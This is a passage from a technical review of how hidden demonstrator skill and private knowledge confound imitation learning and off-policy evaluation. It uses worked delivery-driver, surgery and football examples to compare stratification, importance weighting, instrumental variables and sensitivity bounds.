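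The reward-using method showed the opposite pattern, succeeding 60% of the time with the better pair's data alone and 53% with everyone's. Confounding could produce this result if the method attributed people's skill to the movements they favoured. But the evidence for this is thin. The figures average only three training runs, and the 53% has a standard deviation of five points. Methods that learn values from a fixed log can also fail for reasons unrelated to skill, and the table doesn't include the estimated values, so they can't be compared with the true ones. The log also records the arm's movements in detail, which leaves little room for hidden execution skill.

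In a cleaner test, operators of known skill would do the task twice, once grasping the nut however they chose and once grasping it in a randomly assigned way. If the values learned from the first set of demonstrations didn't match the success rates in the second, the operators' choices would have distorted those values. The laundry-folding and shop robots described earlier would be good candidates for this test.

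### When demonstrators know more than the record shows

Experienced people also act on knowledge that isn't in the log. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can cause errors in sequence models, which predict each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as language models do.

In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on this log predicts the expert perfectly. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a 50% chance, and after the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty.

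Now suppose the model has to choose. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1, and then uses that choice to predict what comes next. In the training data, box 1 was opened only when it held the prize, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, and half the time it is wrong. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. To avoid it, the model would have to treat its own choice as an intervention, do(a), which carries no information about where the prize is. Its predicted chance of a prize would then stay at 1/2.

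Feedback sometimes fails to correct the error. Ortega and colleagues also describe a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model starts playing machine 3, which is a bad one. Four plays will typically bring three failures and one payout, which should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any one of the others, by nine. But an expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. A model that treats its own four plays as an expert's also multiplies the odds by six for each play, so they end up 144 times higher than they started. In two of three simulated runs of 20 plays, a model like this got stuck on a bad machine. A model that treated its plays as interventions found the best machine in all three.

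Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar game for 2,000 steps. In the settings where cloning failed, the learner picked a machine at random and kept playing it, so it was right one time in five. Developers of self-driving systems had already seen learners similarly repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration command. In the game, learners that trained on the consequences of their own actions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

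Cloning worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes. The slot machines show why. If the expert had played the best machine only 28% of the time and each of the others 18%, the same four plays would have lowered the odds on machine 3 by about a third, even for a model that mistook its own plays for the expert's. A longer memory can also make cloning worse. In a simulated running task where only the expert knew the target speed, cloning's performance dropped sharply when the learner could see the last five steps. Performance did not drop sharply for a learner that received the expert's corrections on its own attempts.

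These are cases of missing information. Ortega and colleagues distinguish self-delusion from ordinary confounding in observational data, although a hidden variable causes both. Ordinary confounding makes the estimated value of an action wrong before the learner acts, while self-delusion begins when the learner acts and treats its own choice as evidence about the hidden variable.

Hidden skill could also cause self-delusion if the recorded actions don't capture it. If the delivery log includes the moves at the bridge, a sequence model that happens to take the shortcut will then choose moves like the experts who took it, so it will succeed as often as it predicts. If the log records only "drive on", the model will predict the same success rate, but its actual success will depend on how well it steers.

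More demonstrations wouldn't solve the problem. To train the model properly, the expert would have to say what they would do after each of the model's own choices. If the expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with box 2 is no substitute, because the prize was in a different place that time.

One way to handle information missing from demonstrations is to let the learner experiment. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) uses demonstrations to estimate how common the possible hidden situations are. The learner then works out by trial and error which one it is in. One example is a tutoring system that learns from teachers who knew each student's learning style, which the records leave out. The method doesn't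 address uncertainty about skill, because it assumes that the analyst already knows how competent the experts are.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, work with a fixed log and distinguish two kinds of hidden variable. In their example, airline staff set ticket prices partly according to seasonal demand, which they know about but the log omits. Fluctuating operating costs also change the price, and neither the staff nor the log has them at the time. The recorded action is

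aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

where π_E is the expert's policy, uₜ is what only the expert knows, and εₜ is noise that even the expert can't see. The noise affects the states as well as the actions, so cloning absorbs some of it into the policy.

The method assumes that the noise fades, so that the noise at step t is unrelated to the noise k steps earlier. The history up to that earlier point, hₜ₋ₖ, can then serve as an instrument, which is a variable that helps to predict the current state but is unrelated to the current noise. The method looks for a policy, π_h, whose errors average zero whatever that earlier history was:

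E[ aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ ] = 0

This recovers the expert's average action given the recorded history, but not the hidden variables or what the expert would do for each value of them.

In simulations of ticket pricing and three moving robots, the method came closer to the expert than its competitors, while plain cloning learned nothing useful. The method's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. In the pricing task, when the noise lasted 20 steps, it did about as well as a method that ignores the expert's private knowledge.

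Intermittent clumsiness might count as noise that fades over time, but lasting skill wouldn't, because the same person was at the controls however far back the analyst looks. The analyst also generally can't confirm the right value of k from the log. The method requires the noise to be additive to the action, and Shao and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails in healthcare. Their experiments combine missing information with a kind of confounding, but that confounding distorts the copied actions, and the method doesn't estimate action values.

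### Skill in records of games and sport

Public game records are better for studying the effects of skill because they usually show who played and who won. Beliaev and colleagues applied ILEED to chess endgames with only kings and pawns, from a database of about 10 million online games by players rated between 1,000 and 2,000. They divided the players into five groups by rating, without giving the model the order of the groups. The estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.921 to 0.933, though the top two groups were almost identical. So moves alone can reveal something about skill. But the model didn't use the results of the games, so it can't show whether strong players make their favourite moves look better than they are.

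Football comes closer to isolating skill. In Davis and Robberechts's work on Messi's finishing, discussed earlier, the standard model valued his 1,862 shots at 247.4 goals. They then averaged their adjusted model over nine groups of players, defined by position and shooting frequency, and weighted each group by its number of players. This reduces the influence of frequent shooters, and it valued the same shots at 225.0 goals. By this measure, the standard values were about 10% too high for an average player.

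This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring skill confounding directly, but skill may not explain the whole effect. The model included only where the player shot from and with which part of the body. Players who shoot often may also get clearer chances from the same spot, with fewer defenders in the way, in which case part of the 10% would reflect missing information. Davis and Robberechts also looked at the 63 players who scored at least five goals in one Premier League season. Those who beat the standard model's expectation did so by 17% on average, and those who beat the adjusted model's did so by 20%, but the ranking of players barely changed.

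Mahmudlu, Karakuş and colleagues (2025), in *What If They Took the Shot?*, found smaller differences between players. They used 35,700 shots from four leagues and a more detailed description of each chance, including the goalkeeper's position, the number of defenders in the way and the shooting technique. They fitted their models to the earlier part of the season and tested them on the later part. Describing the chance reduced the prediction error (log loss) from 0.3295 to 0.2669. Adding the shooter's identity reduced it only to 0.2668.

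In their main model, a player whose finishing is one standard deviation better than average would score about 10.8% of the time from chances that an average player scores 10% of the time. If that's right, differences in finishing skill can distort shot values only slightly. Even if such players took every shot, a chance worth 10% for an average player would appear to be worth about 10.8%.

The estimate is very uncertain, though, and the data could also fit a spread more than twice as large or close to zero. Mahmudlu and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated players whose true abilities they knew. Even with 300 shots per player, it confirmed none of the 1,763 comparisons between players who differed by more than one percentage point. Luck is a large part of the problem. In Davis and Robberechts's simulations, a finisher 25% better than average who took 100 shots in a season beat expectation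 by 2.4 goals on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0.

The two studies may therefore be compatible. Some of the apparent finishing skill in the simpler model could be the quality of the chances, which the more detailed model describes better. The detailed model may also hide some skill, because it adjusts for technique, and better finishers may choose better techniques. Messi is an extreme case, so a bias of 10% in the value of his shots may not apply to other players.

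## Is it enough to record who acted?

Football records name the player who took each shot, and a delivery firm could just as easily record who drove. The driver would then no longer be a hidden variable, and an analyst could adjust for it. For the delivery firm, this adjustment removes the whole error.

### Adjusting for the driver

The pooled log averages over the drivers who happened to take a route. The adjusted calculation averages over all the drivers:

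pooled: p(y | s, a) = Σₕ P(h | s, a) · p(y | s, a, h)

adjusted: p(y | s, do(a)) = Σₕ P(h | s) · p(y | s, a, h)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the condition for adjusting for recorded variables, known as the backdoor criterion. The variables must block every path that connects the action to what follows through a common cause, and none of them may be a consequence of the action. The driver's name qualifies if skill is the only hidden common cause. A skill rating that the firm updates after each trip doesn't qualify, because it partly reflects how that trip went.

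Statisticians call this adjustment stratification. For the delivery firm, it gives the average driver's success rates as 65% for the shortcut and 77.5% for the safe route.

Importance weighting gives the same answer if it uses each driver's own propensity. Experts take the shortcut on 80% of their trips and novices on 10%, so each expert shortcut trip counts 1.25 times and each novice shortcut trip counts ten times. The experts' 360 successes become 450 and the novices' 20 become 200, for a total of 650 out of 1,000, or 65%. With the pooled propensity, the estimate would return to 84%.

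In longer tasks, averaging across drivers has to come last. Suppose a route crosses two bridges, and half the drivers are experts, who get across each bridge 90% of the time, while the other half are novices, who get across 40% of the time. An expert crosses both bridges 81% of the time and a novice 16%, so the average is 48.5%. Averaging at each bridge instead gives 65% of 65%, or about 42%, because that calculation wrongly assumes an expert could be replaced by a novice between bridges, or the reverse. An analyst should therefore estimate each driver's action values separately and then average them at the start of the trip.

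### Estimators for several logging policies

Statisticians have studied logs from several known sources for some time, but mostly for a different purpose. In *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017) consider companies that keep replacing the software that chooses their advertisements or news stories. Each version is a logging policy with known propensities. The result depends only on the context and the action, not on which version chose the action. Under this assumption, all three of their estimators are unbiased, and they ask which has the lowest variance.

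The first estimator divides by the propensity of the policy that logged the row. The second divides by the average propensity across all the policies. The third makes a separate estimate from each policy's rows and gives the more precise estimates more weight. In an example with one row from each of two policies, the target policy picks the better output 80% of the time, while one logging policy picks it 90% of the time and the other 20%. The first estimator has a variance of 64.27 and the second 12.43. Discarding the row from the badly matched policy reduces the variance to 4.27. The third estimator gives that row a weight of about 2%, which brings the variance to 4.19.

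Agarwal and colleagues could not say whether the second or third estimator was better in general. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, found an estimator that is at least as good as both in large samples. It uses the average propensities and a model of the expected reward. They also proved that knowing which policy logged each row doesn't lower the best achievable variance. The information can still help when the reward model is imperfect. In tests on handwritten digits, accounting for the separate sources when fitting the model reduced the error by up to 45%.

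These results depend on the assumption that the same action in the same context has the same expected reward whoever logged it. Execution skill violates this. If the delivery log contains only the route and the result, the estimators give these values in a large sample:

| Estimator | Shortcut | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Each driver's own propensity | 65% | 77.5% |
| Average propensity | 84% | 66% |
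| Average propensity with a reward model | 84% | 66% |
| Separate estimates, weighted by precision | 86% | 63% |

Weighting estimates by their precision makes the bias worse than ignoring who acted. Experts take the shortcut often, so their estimate of its value is precise and gets 92% of the weight, while their estimate for the safe route gets only 7%. *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2020) also combines separate estimates to minimise variance, and would have the same problem if people differed in execution skill.

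Including the driver in the state fixes this. The expected reward then depends only on the state and the action again, and the propensity given the state is the driver's own. Kallus and colleagues' estimator now uses a separate reward model for each driver, combined with that driver's propensities, and gives 65% and 77.5%.

### Why pooled propensities can't be multiplied

If skill affects results only through the recorded actions, the average propensity is safe to use for a single decision. It can give wrong estimates over a whole trajectory, because the same person made every decision.

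Suppose both delivery routes end at the same yard, where one move always delivers the parcel and the other always loses it. Experts make the right move 90% of the time and novices 40%, whichever route they took. The target policy is to take the shortcut and then make the right move, so its true value is 100%.

Among the 1,000 logged trips, 380 match this policy (360 by experts and 20 by novices). The pooled propensity is 45% for the shortcut and 65% for the right move at the yard. Multiplying them gives 29.25%, so each matching trip counts 3.42 times, and the estimated success rate is 130%. The same calculation gives 76% for the safe route followed by the right move, although that policy also always succeeds.

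The error comes from treating the two moves as independent. The probability of a logged trajectory τ is

P(τ) = Σₕ P(h) · p(s₀) · Πₜ βₕ(aₜ | sₜ) · P(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, assumed to be the same for everyone. If skill acts only through recorded actions, the last factor doesn't depend on h. The target policy's trajectories contain the same factor and the same p(s₀), so both cancel in the ratio. The correct weight is

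w(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / Σₕ P(h) · Πₜ βₕ(aₜ | sₜ)

The denominator multiplies each person's propensities, then averages the products over people. For the shortcut and the right move, it is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) / 2, or 38%. Each of the 380 matching trips then counts 1/0.38 times, which gives 100%.

An analyst without names can get the same denominator from propensities that depend on the history. By the chain rule of probability,

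Σₕ P(h) · Πₜ βₕ(aₜ | sₜ) = Πₜ b(aₜ | everything recorded up to sₜ)

A driver who took the shortcut is probably an expert, so the propensity of the right move at the yard is 84% after the shortcut and 49% after the safe route. Multiplying 45% by 84% gives 38% again. In the earlier bridge and roundabout example, the current state already showed which route the driver had taken, so the ordinary pooled propensities would have worked.

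This is a stronger reason to use history than the one Zhou and colleagues give. They show that conditioning on history lowers the variance of trajectory weighting even if the true behaviour policy depends only on the current state. When data from different people are pooled without recording who acted, the behaviour policy does depend on history, and leaving history out causes a bias that more data won't remove.

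Another solution is to weight single rows instead of whole trajectories. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, treat data from several unknown policies as if one mixed policy had produced them. Each row's weight is the pooled ratio π(a | s) / b(a | s), multiplied by how many times as often the target policy visits that state as the log does. Every trip passes through the yard under either policy, so the second factor is 1 there. The 650 right moves each count 1/0.65 times, and the estimate is 100%. Pooling even helps here, because it matches the best way of combining separate estimates from each policy. Kallus and colleagues extend the idea to logs with any distribution of states. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, conditioning on history increases the variance of this kind of weighting.

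If execution skill is hidden, all these versions fail because the rewards and next states depend on the person. The analyst must know who acted and divide by the product of that person's own propensities. This gives each person's value under the target policy, averaged over people, but the estimate is much noisier. In the yard example, each of the 20 matching novice trips would count 25 times, compared with 2.6 times under weights that average over people.

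### Where a name isn't enough

Suppose novices never take the shortcut. With stratification, their success rate is blank, so the analyst can at least see that data is missing. Weighting by each driver's own propensity gives an estimate that doesn't show this. The experts' 360 successes count as 450, the novices add nothing, and the estimate is 45%. Weighting by the average propensity, which is now 40%, gives 90%. If novices would have succeeded 40% of the time, the right answer is still 65%, but the log is consistent with anything from 45% to 95%. Estimators that use separate propensities need more overlap, because every driver must sometimes take the action. With average propensities, it is enough that some drivers do.

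Having few records per person causes much the same problem. If 50 experts and 50 novices made ten trips each, about 17 of the novices would never have taken the shortcut and about five of the experts would never have taken the safe route. The analyst could group drivers by experience or use a hierarchical model, which pulls each driver's estimated success rate towards those of similar drivers. Grouping leaves some confounding if the drivers in a group still differ in both skill and habits.

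A driver's skill can also change while the name stays the same. If ten people made all 1,000 trips, each driving like a novice for the first 50 and like an expert for the last 50, they would take the shortcut more often as they improved. Comparing the routes separately for each driver would then give about 84% and 66%, the same error that recording names was meant to remove. Adjusting for the number of previous trips as well would fix this, provided that people improve at similar rates.

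Skill can also vary by subtask. Experts are 50 points better than novices on the shortcut and 35 points better on the safe route. A regression that gives each group a single skill bonus puts the safe route 10.4 points ahead instead of 12.5. The difference is small here, but it could be large for robot operators who are good at grasping and bad at pouring. Estimating each person's success at each subtask solves this but leaves less data for each estimate.

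An analyst can reweight results stratified by driver to match any mix of the firm's drivers, but those results don't give the action values for a robot whose execution skill is unlike any driver's. Recording more drivers' names won't help with this unless the analyst is willing to assume how results change with some measurable skill and can measure that skill in the robot.

Finally, recording the driver's name doesn't capture what the driver noticed that day. If drivers take the shortcut only when they see that the road is clear, comparing each driver's own trips still overestimates the shortcut's value. Liao and colleagues note that learning from confounded logs requires further causal assumptions or auxiliary variables. An instrument is one such variable, and the driver's name looks like a candidate.

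### Using identity as an instrument

An instrument is a variable that shifts the action and affects the result only through the action. Economists often use the identity of a decision-maker as an instrument. In *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025) count at least 136 such studies, on subjects including pre-trial detention, foster care, patents and medical treatment.

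The idea relies on some judges being harsher than others. In New Jersey in 1932, criminologists found that the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to that court, and the most lenient 33.6%. Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike, so a difference in what later happens to them should come from the extra imprisonment. If the severe judge's defendants were 2.4 percentage points less likely to have a job five years later, dividing by the 24.1-point difference in imprisonment would give an effect of about −10 points. With many judges, the formula is

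effect = Cov(Y, p(J)) / Cov(D, p(J))

where Y is the outcome, D is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the rest, and p(J) is the treatment rate of the judge who had the case. Researchers usually leave a person's own case out when they estimate the judge's rate, because otherwise the case helps to predict itself. That matters most when each judge has few cases.

The method requires that assignment to judges be random, at least among similar cases, and that judges differ in how often they choose the treatment. Judges must also affect the outcome only through that treatment (the exclusion restriction). If the effect varies from person to person, the method also needs monotonicity, which in its strict form means that a harsher judge would imprison anyone a more lenient judge would imprison.

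If these conditions hold, it doesn't matter what the judge privately noticed about a defendant. Stratifying by name compares choices made by the same person, so that person's private information can distort the estimate. The instrument avoids this problem by comparing different people, but their skill can then distort the estimate.

In the delivery log, experts succeed on 91% of all their trips and novices on 58%. Experts also take the shortcut more often, by 70 percentage points. Dividing the 33-point gap in success by the 70-point gap in shortcut use gives the shortcut an apparent benefit of 47 points. The true effect for the average driver is −12.5 points, so this estimate is further off than the +18 from the pooled log.

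If skill adds the same amount to the result whichever action a person takes, the error has a simple form:

error = difference in success due to skill / difference in how often people take the action

For the surgeons in the first example, this is 30 points divided by 0.6, so keyhole surgery appears to add 50 points when it adds nothing. If veterans chose keyhole surgery 55% of the time and beginners 45%, the gap in the pooled log would shrink from 18 points to 3, but the instrument's error would grow to 300. More similar habits reduce confounding by skill in a pooled log but increase the error from this misuse of an instrument.

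Judges suit the method better than surgeons because they decide on detention but don't carry it out. Even so, Chyn and colleagues warn that the exclusion restriction fails if the same judge also makes decisions about a defendant's legal representation that affect the outcome. Demonstrators nearly always carry out the action they choose, so if execution skill varies, using their identity as the instrument violates the restriction almost by definition.

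Skill in choosing causes a different problem. Chyn and colleagues model a judge who detains a defendant when the estimated risk of misconduct exceeds a threshold. The threshold reflects leniency, but judges may also differ in how well they find and interpret information. Doctors, too, differ in diagnostic skill as well as surgical skill. Suppose an operation raises the chance of recovery by 40 percentage points for half of all patients and lowers it by 20 for the others. Out of every 100 patients, a good diagnostician operates on the 50 who benefit, and 20 more recover than would without surgery. A poor diagnostician operates on 60 at random, and only six more recover. Both operate equally well, so the exclusion restriction holds. But the poor diagnostician does ten more operations and has 14 fewer recoveries, so the method estimates that an operation lowers the chance of recovery by 140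 points, when the true average effect is +10. Monotonicity fails because the doctor who operates more often turns away some patients whom the other would treat.

Data can reveal some violations of exclusion. If the effect is constant and the instrument is valid, plotting drivers' success rates against how often they take the shortcut should give points on a straight line, apart from chance variation. Drivers who take the shortcut equally often but have different success rates would be evidence against exclusion. But if skill rises steadily with use of the shortcut, the points can still lie on a line with the wrong slope. The check also needs more than two groups of drivers, because a line can always be drawn through two points.

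### Instruments in off-policy evaluation

*An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* extends the method to decisions over many steps. In its example, a video platform wants to know whether showing an advertisement leads people to download an app. Rival companies' bids affect both whether the advertisement appears and whether people download a rival's app instead. The instrument, z, is whether the app's company bids for the slot.

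Let p₁(s) and p₀(s) be the chances that the advertisement appears with and without a bid. The method weights the two kinds of row so that the advertisement appears as often as it would under the target policy:

c(1 | s) = [ π(1 | s) − p₀(s) ] / [ p₁(s) − p₀(s) ]

c(0 | s) = [ p₁(s) − π(1 | s) ] / [ p₁(s) − p₀(s) ]

The weights add up to one, but either can be negative. Over several steps, the method combines them with the logged probabilities of the actions, rewards and next states. In the delivery log, with "expert or novice" as the instrument, the weights are 1.29 for experts and −0.29 for novices for a target policy of always taking the shortcut. The estimated success rate is just over 100% for that policy and 53% for the safe route.

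Skill violates several of the method's assumptions. If skill is the instrument, it has to satisfy exclusion, meaning that it can affect the reward and the next state only through the action. If skill is instead the hidden confounder and something else is the instrument, skill must not change the effect of the action, but experts lose 5 points by taking the shortcut and novices lose 20. The method also assumes that the confounder at each step depends only on the current state, whereas a driver's skill lasts for the whole trip.

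Working step by step helps if all the differences in skill appear as recorded moves. A driver's name can then satisfy exclusion for the next state, because the same move has the same consequences for everyone. The name still fails exclusion for the whole return, because the driver's later moves also affect the return.

*Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses two stages. The first predicts features of the state and action from the instrument, and the second relates rewards to those predictions. The confounder is an error added to the reward, and it must average zero for every value of the instrument. If the instrument is the driver's name, this assumption fails when some drivers consistently do better than others with the same recorded action. The instrument must also vary in enough ways to separate all the features. With 20 states, four actions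 and a separate feature for each combination, using names alone would require at least 80 demonstrators.

*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) offers a test that identifies valid instruments from the data under certain assumptions. The method handles persistent confounders if their influence stays the same over time, but it may do worse when the influence changes, as it could when a demonstrator gains practice. It learns to imitate the demonstrator rather than estimate action values.

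A better instrument than the driver's name would influence the choice of route without affecting the driving. For example, the firm could send a message suggesting the shortcut before a random half of trips. The message wouldn't change how well anyone drives, and because it is sent at random, it would be unrelated to skill and weather. If experts and novices followed it equally often, and nobody responded by doing the opposite, the estimated effect of the shortcut would be −12.5 points. If only novices followed it, the estimate would be −20, and if only experts did, −5. In all three cases the firm would conclude that the safe route is better, even if it had never recorded who drove.

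## How tightly can the error be bounded when skill is hidden?

A firm that never recorded who drove and can't run an experiment can still use sensitivity analysis to estimate how wrong the action values learned from its log might be. It assumes a limit on how strongly hidden factors affect people's choices, then finds the lowest and highest action values that fit both the log and that limit.

### From habits to weights

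Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, sets the limit on the odds of an action, which are the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it. The sensitivity parameter, Γ (gamma), is the largest factor by which one person's odds may differ from the pooled odds in either direction:

1/Γ ≤ [ βₕ(a | s) / (1 − βₕ(a | s)) ] / [ b(a | s) / (1 − b(a | s)) ] ≤ Γ

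Here βₕ is person h's own behaviour policy and b is the pooled one. If Γ is 1, everyone has the same habits and there is no confounding. In the delivery log, the pooled odds of taking the shortcut are 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The experts' odds are 4, about 4.9 times the pooled odds, and the novices' odds are 0.11, which is lower than the pooled odds by a factor of about 7.4. The true Γ is therefore about 7.4, although the firm cannot know this.

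With names, the firm could recover the average driver's 65% by giving each shortcut trip a weight of b(a | s) / βₕ(a | s), which is 0.45/0.8 = 0.5625 for an expert's trip and 0.45/0.1 = 4.5 for a novice's. Without names, it can't calculate these weights, but Γ limits how large or small they can be:

b + (1 − b)/Γ ≤ weight ≤ b + Γ(1 − b)

For the shortcut, that means weights between 0.52 and 4.5. The weights must also average one over all the shortcut trips, because they change the mix of drivers but not the total number of trips. Bruns-Smith uses a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the sets of weights that meet both conditions and give the lowest and highest success rates.

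When each trip simply succeeds or fails, the search is easy to do by hand. The lowest value comes from giving each of the 380 successful shortcut trips the smallest weight, 0.525, so that together they count as 199 trips. The 70 failures must then count as the other 251 trips, or 3.6 each, which is within the limit. This gives a success rate of 199/450, or 44%. For the highest value, the failures get the smallest weight and count as 37 trips, so the success rate is 413/450, or 92%. The same steps for the safe route, where weights can range from 0.61 to 3.9, give 223/550 and 437/550.

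| | Shortcut | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the log | 84% | 66% |
| Lowest value with Γ = 7.4 | 44% | 41% |
| Highest value with Γ = 7.4 | 92% | 79% |
| True value for the average driver | 65% | 77.5% |

Each range contains the true value for its route, but the ranges overlap so much that the firm can't tell which route is better. That is the correct result, because the log doesn't contain enough information to rank them. Without the rule that weights average one, the analysis would be even less useful, with an upper bound of 380% for the shortcut.

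The two ranges first meet when Γ is about 2.2. So if every driver took the shortcut on between 27% and 64% of trips, hidden differences between drivers couldn't explain its advantage, and the firm could trust the log's ranking. A larger Γ only widens the ranges, so sensitivity analysis can cast doubt on the shortcut's advantage but can never show that the safe route is better.

### When skill affects a single decision

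Namkoong and colleagues apply the idea to tasks with several steps, assuming that a hidden factor influences only one known decision. The factor may affect results for the rest of the task, as long as later decisions depend only on what the log records. A delivery log with a choice of route followed by "drive on" fits, because skill affects one recorded choice and then the whole journey.

To find a lower bound, they fit a regression that penalizes overestimates Γ times as much as underestimates, which pushes the estimate down. They tested this on a simulator of sepsis patients, where unrecorded illnesses affected only the initial decision about antibiotics. When the true Γ was 5, they could conclude from their bounds that giving antibiotics immediately was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. With a cruder method, which multiplies or divides each importance weight by Γ, they could conclude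 this only up to 1.75.

Their Γ compares two people with each other, whereas Bruns-Smith's compares one person with the pool. On their scale, the delivery firm's Γ is 36, because experts take the shortcut 80% of the time and novices 10%, which makes the experts' odds 36 times the novices'. A Γ of 5.6 corresponds to a much smaller difference, roughly that between doctors who prescribe antibiotics in 70% of cases and doctors who prescribe them in 30%.

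*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the numerical search with a formula. To find the lowest value, the formula gives the largest allowed weight to the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of an action's results, or the worst 12% when Γ is 7.4, and the smallest to the rest. The bounds are sharp, so no narrower range would be safe without more assumptions. The formula gives the same ranges for the delivery firm as before, so those were already as narrow as possible. The new method improves how well the bounds can be estimated from limited data, because its estimator has the lowest variance that an unbiased one can have in large samples.

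Hess and colleagues then choose the policy with the best worst-case value. In a simulation with a true Γ of 6, their policy beat random choice by 0.89 points, compared with 0.40 for an earlier robust method by Kallus and Zhou and 0.18 for ordinary doubly robust learning. When Γ was 2, ordinary doubly robust learning did better, by 1.30 to 1.12, so protecting against the worst case lowers performance when confounding is mild. Both the method and these results concern single decisions.

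The delivery firm would still choose wrongly if it picked the route with the best worst case. It would pick the shortcut, whose lowest value is 44%, over the safe route, whose lowest value is 41%. A more cautious rule is to change current practice only if the new policy is certain to be better. Drivers who choose for themselves succeed on 74.5% of trips, well above both lowest values, so the firm would let them keep choosing. Their success rate is higher than if everyone took the shortcut, though slightly lower than if everyone took the safe route.

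### When skill affects every decision

Skill usually influences many decisions in a task, so small differences in habits add up quickly. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the actions have no effect. In a version about skill, experts always succeed and novices always fail, whatever they do. At each step, experts choose action 1 about 59% of the time and novices about 41%, which is a Γ of 2 on the two-person scale. Among people who choose action 1 ten times in a row, experts outnumber novices by 32 to 1. Always choosing action 1 therefore appears to succeed 97% of the time and never choosing it 3%, but the true success rate for both is 50%.

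Bounds on long tasks would be of little use unless Γ were very close to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that if every decision can be confounded, the bounds become uninformative beyond a handful of steps for any realistic Γ.

Much tighter bounds are possible if the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, like a gust of wind. What happens next then depends only on the current state and action, plus chance. This lets Bruns-Smith compute the worst case one step at a time by adding the weight limits to fitted Q-evaluation. A second version models the transitions between states and gives bounds that are at least as tight.

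The table compares the bounds from this second version with those of Namkoong and colleagues, which allow the hidden factor to persist. Only the first decision was confounded, and each method used the true Γ for its own scale.

| Simulated task | Value without confounding | Lower bound if redrawn each step | Lower bound if it may persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Graph | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
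| Mountain car | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |
| Grid world | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

Bruns-Smith attributes the gap to persistence. Some of it may come from other differences between the methods, since one models the task and the other reweights whole trajectories. Using the same numerical Γ for both improved the looser bounds on the first two tasks but left them unusable on the other two.

An analyst can't just choose the tighter bounds when the hidden factor is skill, because the same person acts at every step. Bruns-Smith points out that a hidden factor that persists across steps can bias step-by-step methods even when it has no influence on the actions. Suppose the delivery firm tosses a coin to send each driver along either a flat road, which everyone completes, or an icy one, which 90% of experts and 40% of novices complete. Both roads lead to the same bridge, which again 90% of experts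 and 40% of novices cross. The true success rate for the flat road followed by the bridge is 65%. But many novices on the icy road never reach the bridge, so the drivers who arrive from the two roads combined are better than average, and 69% of them get across. A step-by-step method would therefore estimate 69% for the flat road followed by the bridge. Because a coin chose the road, Γ is exactly 1, so the bounds would show no uncertainty about that estimate.

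For skill, the narrow bounds can be wrong, and the bounds that allow for persistence are often too wide to help. But because skill persists, a person's repeated choices may give some evidence of how skilled they are.

Limiting how far the hidden factor can shift the odds of what happens next can also tighten the bound. Bruns-Smith adds a second parameter, Δ, to set this limit. In the grid world, a Δ of 2 was enough to show that the new policy beat the old one for every Γ tested, up to 10. Without that limit, the conclusion failed before Γ reached 3. These calculations again assume that the hidden factor is redrawn at each step. A small Δ would also be hard to justify for skill. In the delivery log, the novices' odds of success on the shortcut are about one-eighth of the pooled odds.

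### Avoiding actions with uncertain values

Another approach is to penalise actions whose values depend heavily on unknown confounding. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* does this by training several models, called compatible worlds, that all explain the log but make different guesses about the hidden variable. The variance between their estimates of an action's value is its delphic uncertainty, u(s, a). During learning, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of this from the action's target value:

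new target = old target − λ · u(s, a)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method suits skill better than Bruns-Smith's step-by-step bounds do, because it assumes that the hidden variable stays the same throughout a trajectory.

The delivery log fits a world where all drivers are alike, and the shortcut's value is 84% and the safe route's is 66%. It fits equally well with the real world, where the values are 65% and 77.5%. If the learner considered just these two worlds, the variance would be about three times as large for the shortcut as for the safe route, and the penalty would make the safe route look better once λ was above about 28. But the right λ can't be determined from the log, and a different selection of worlds would give a different threshold.

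In a simulation of sepsis treatment with patients' diabetes status hidden, delphic uncertainty rose as confounding grew stronger. Another experiment used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays and deliberately hid some variables, so that policies could be trained on the incomplete data and evaluated on the full data.

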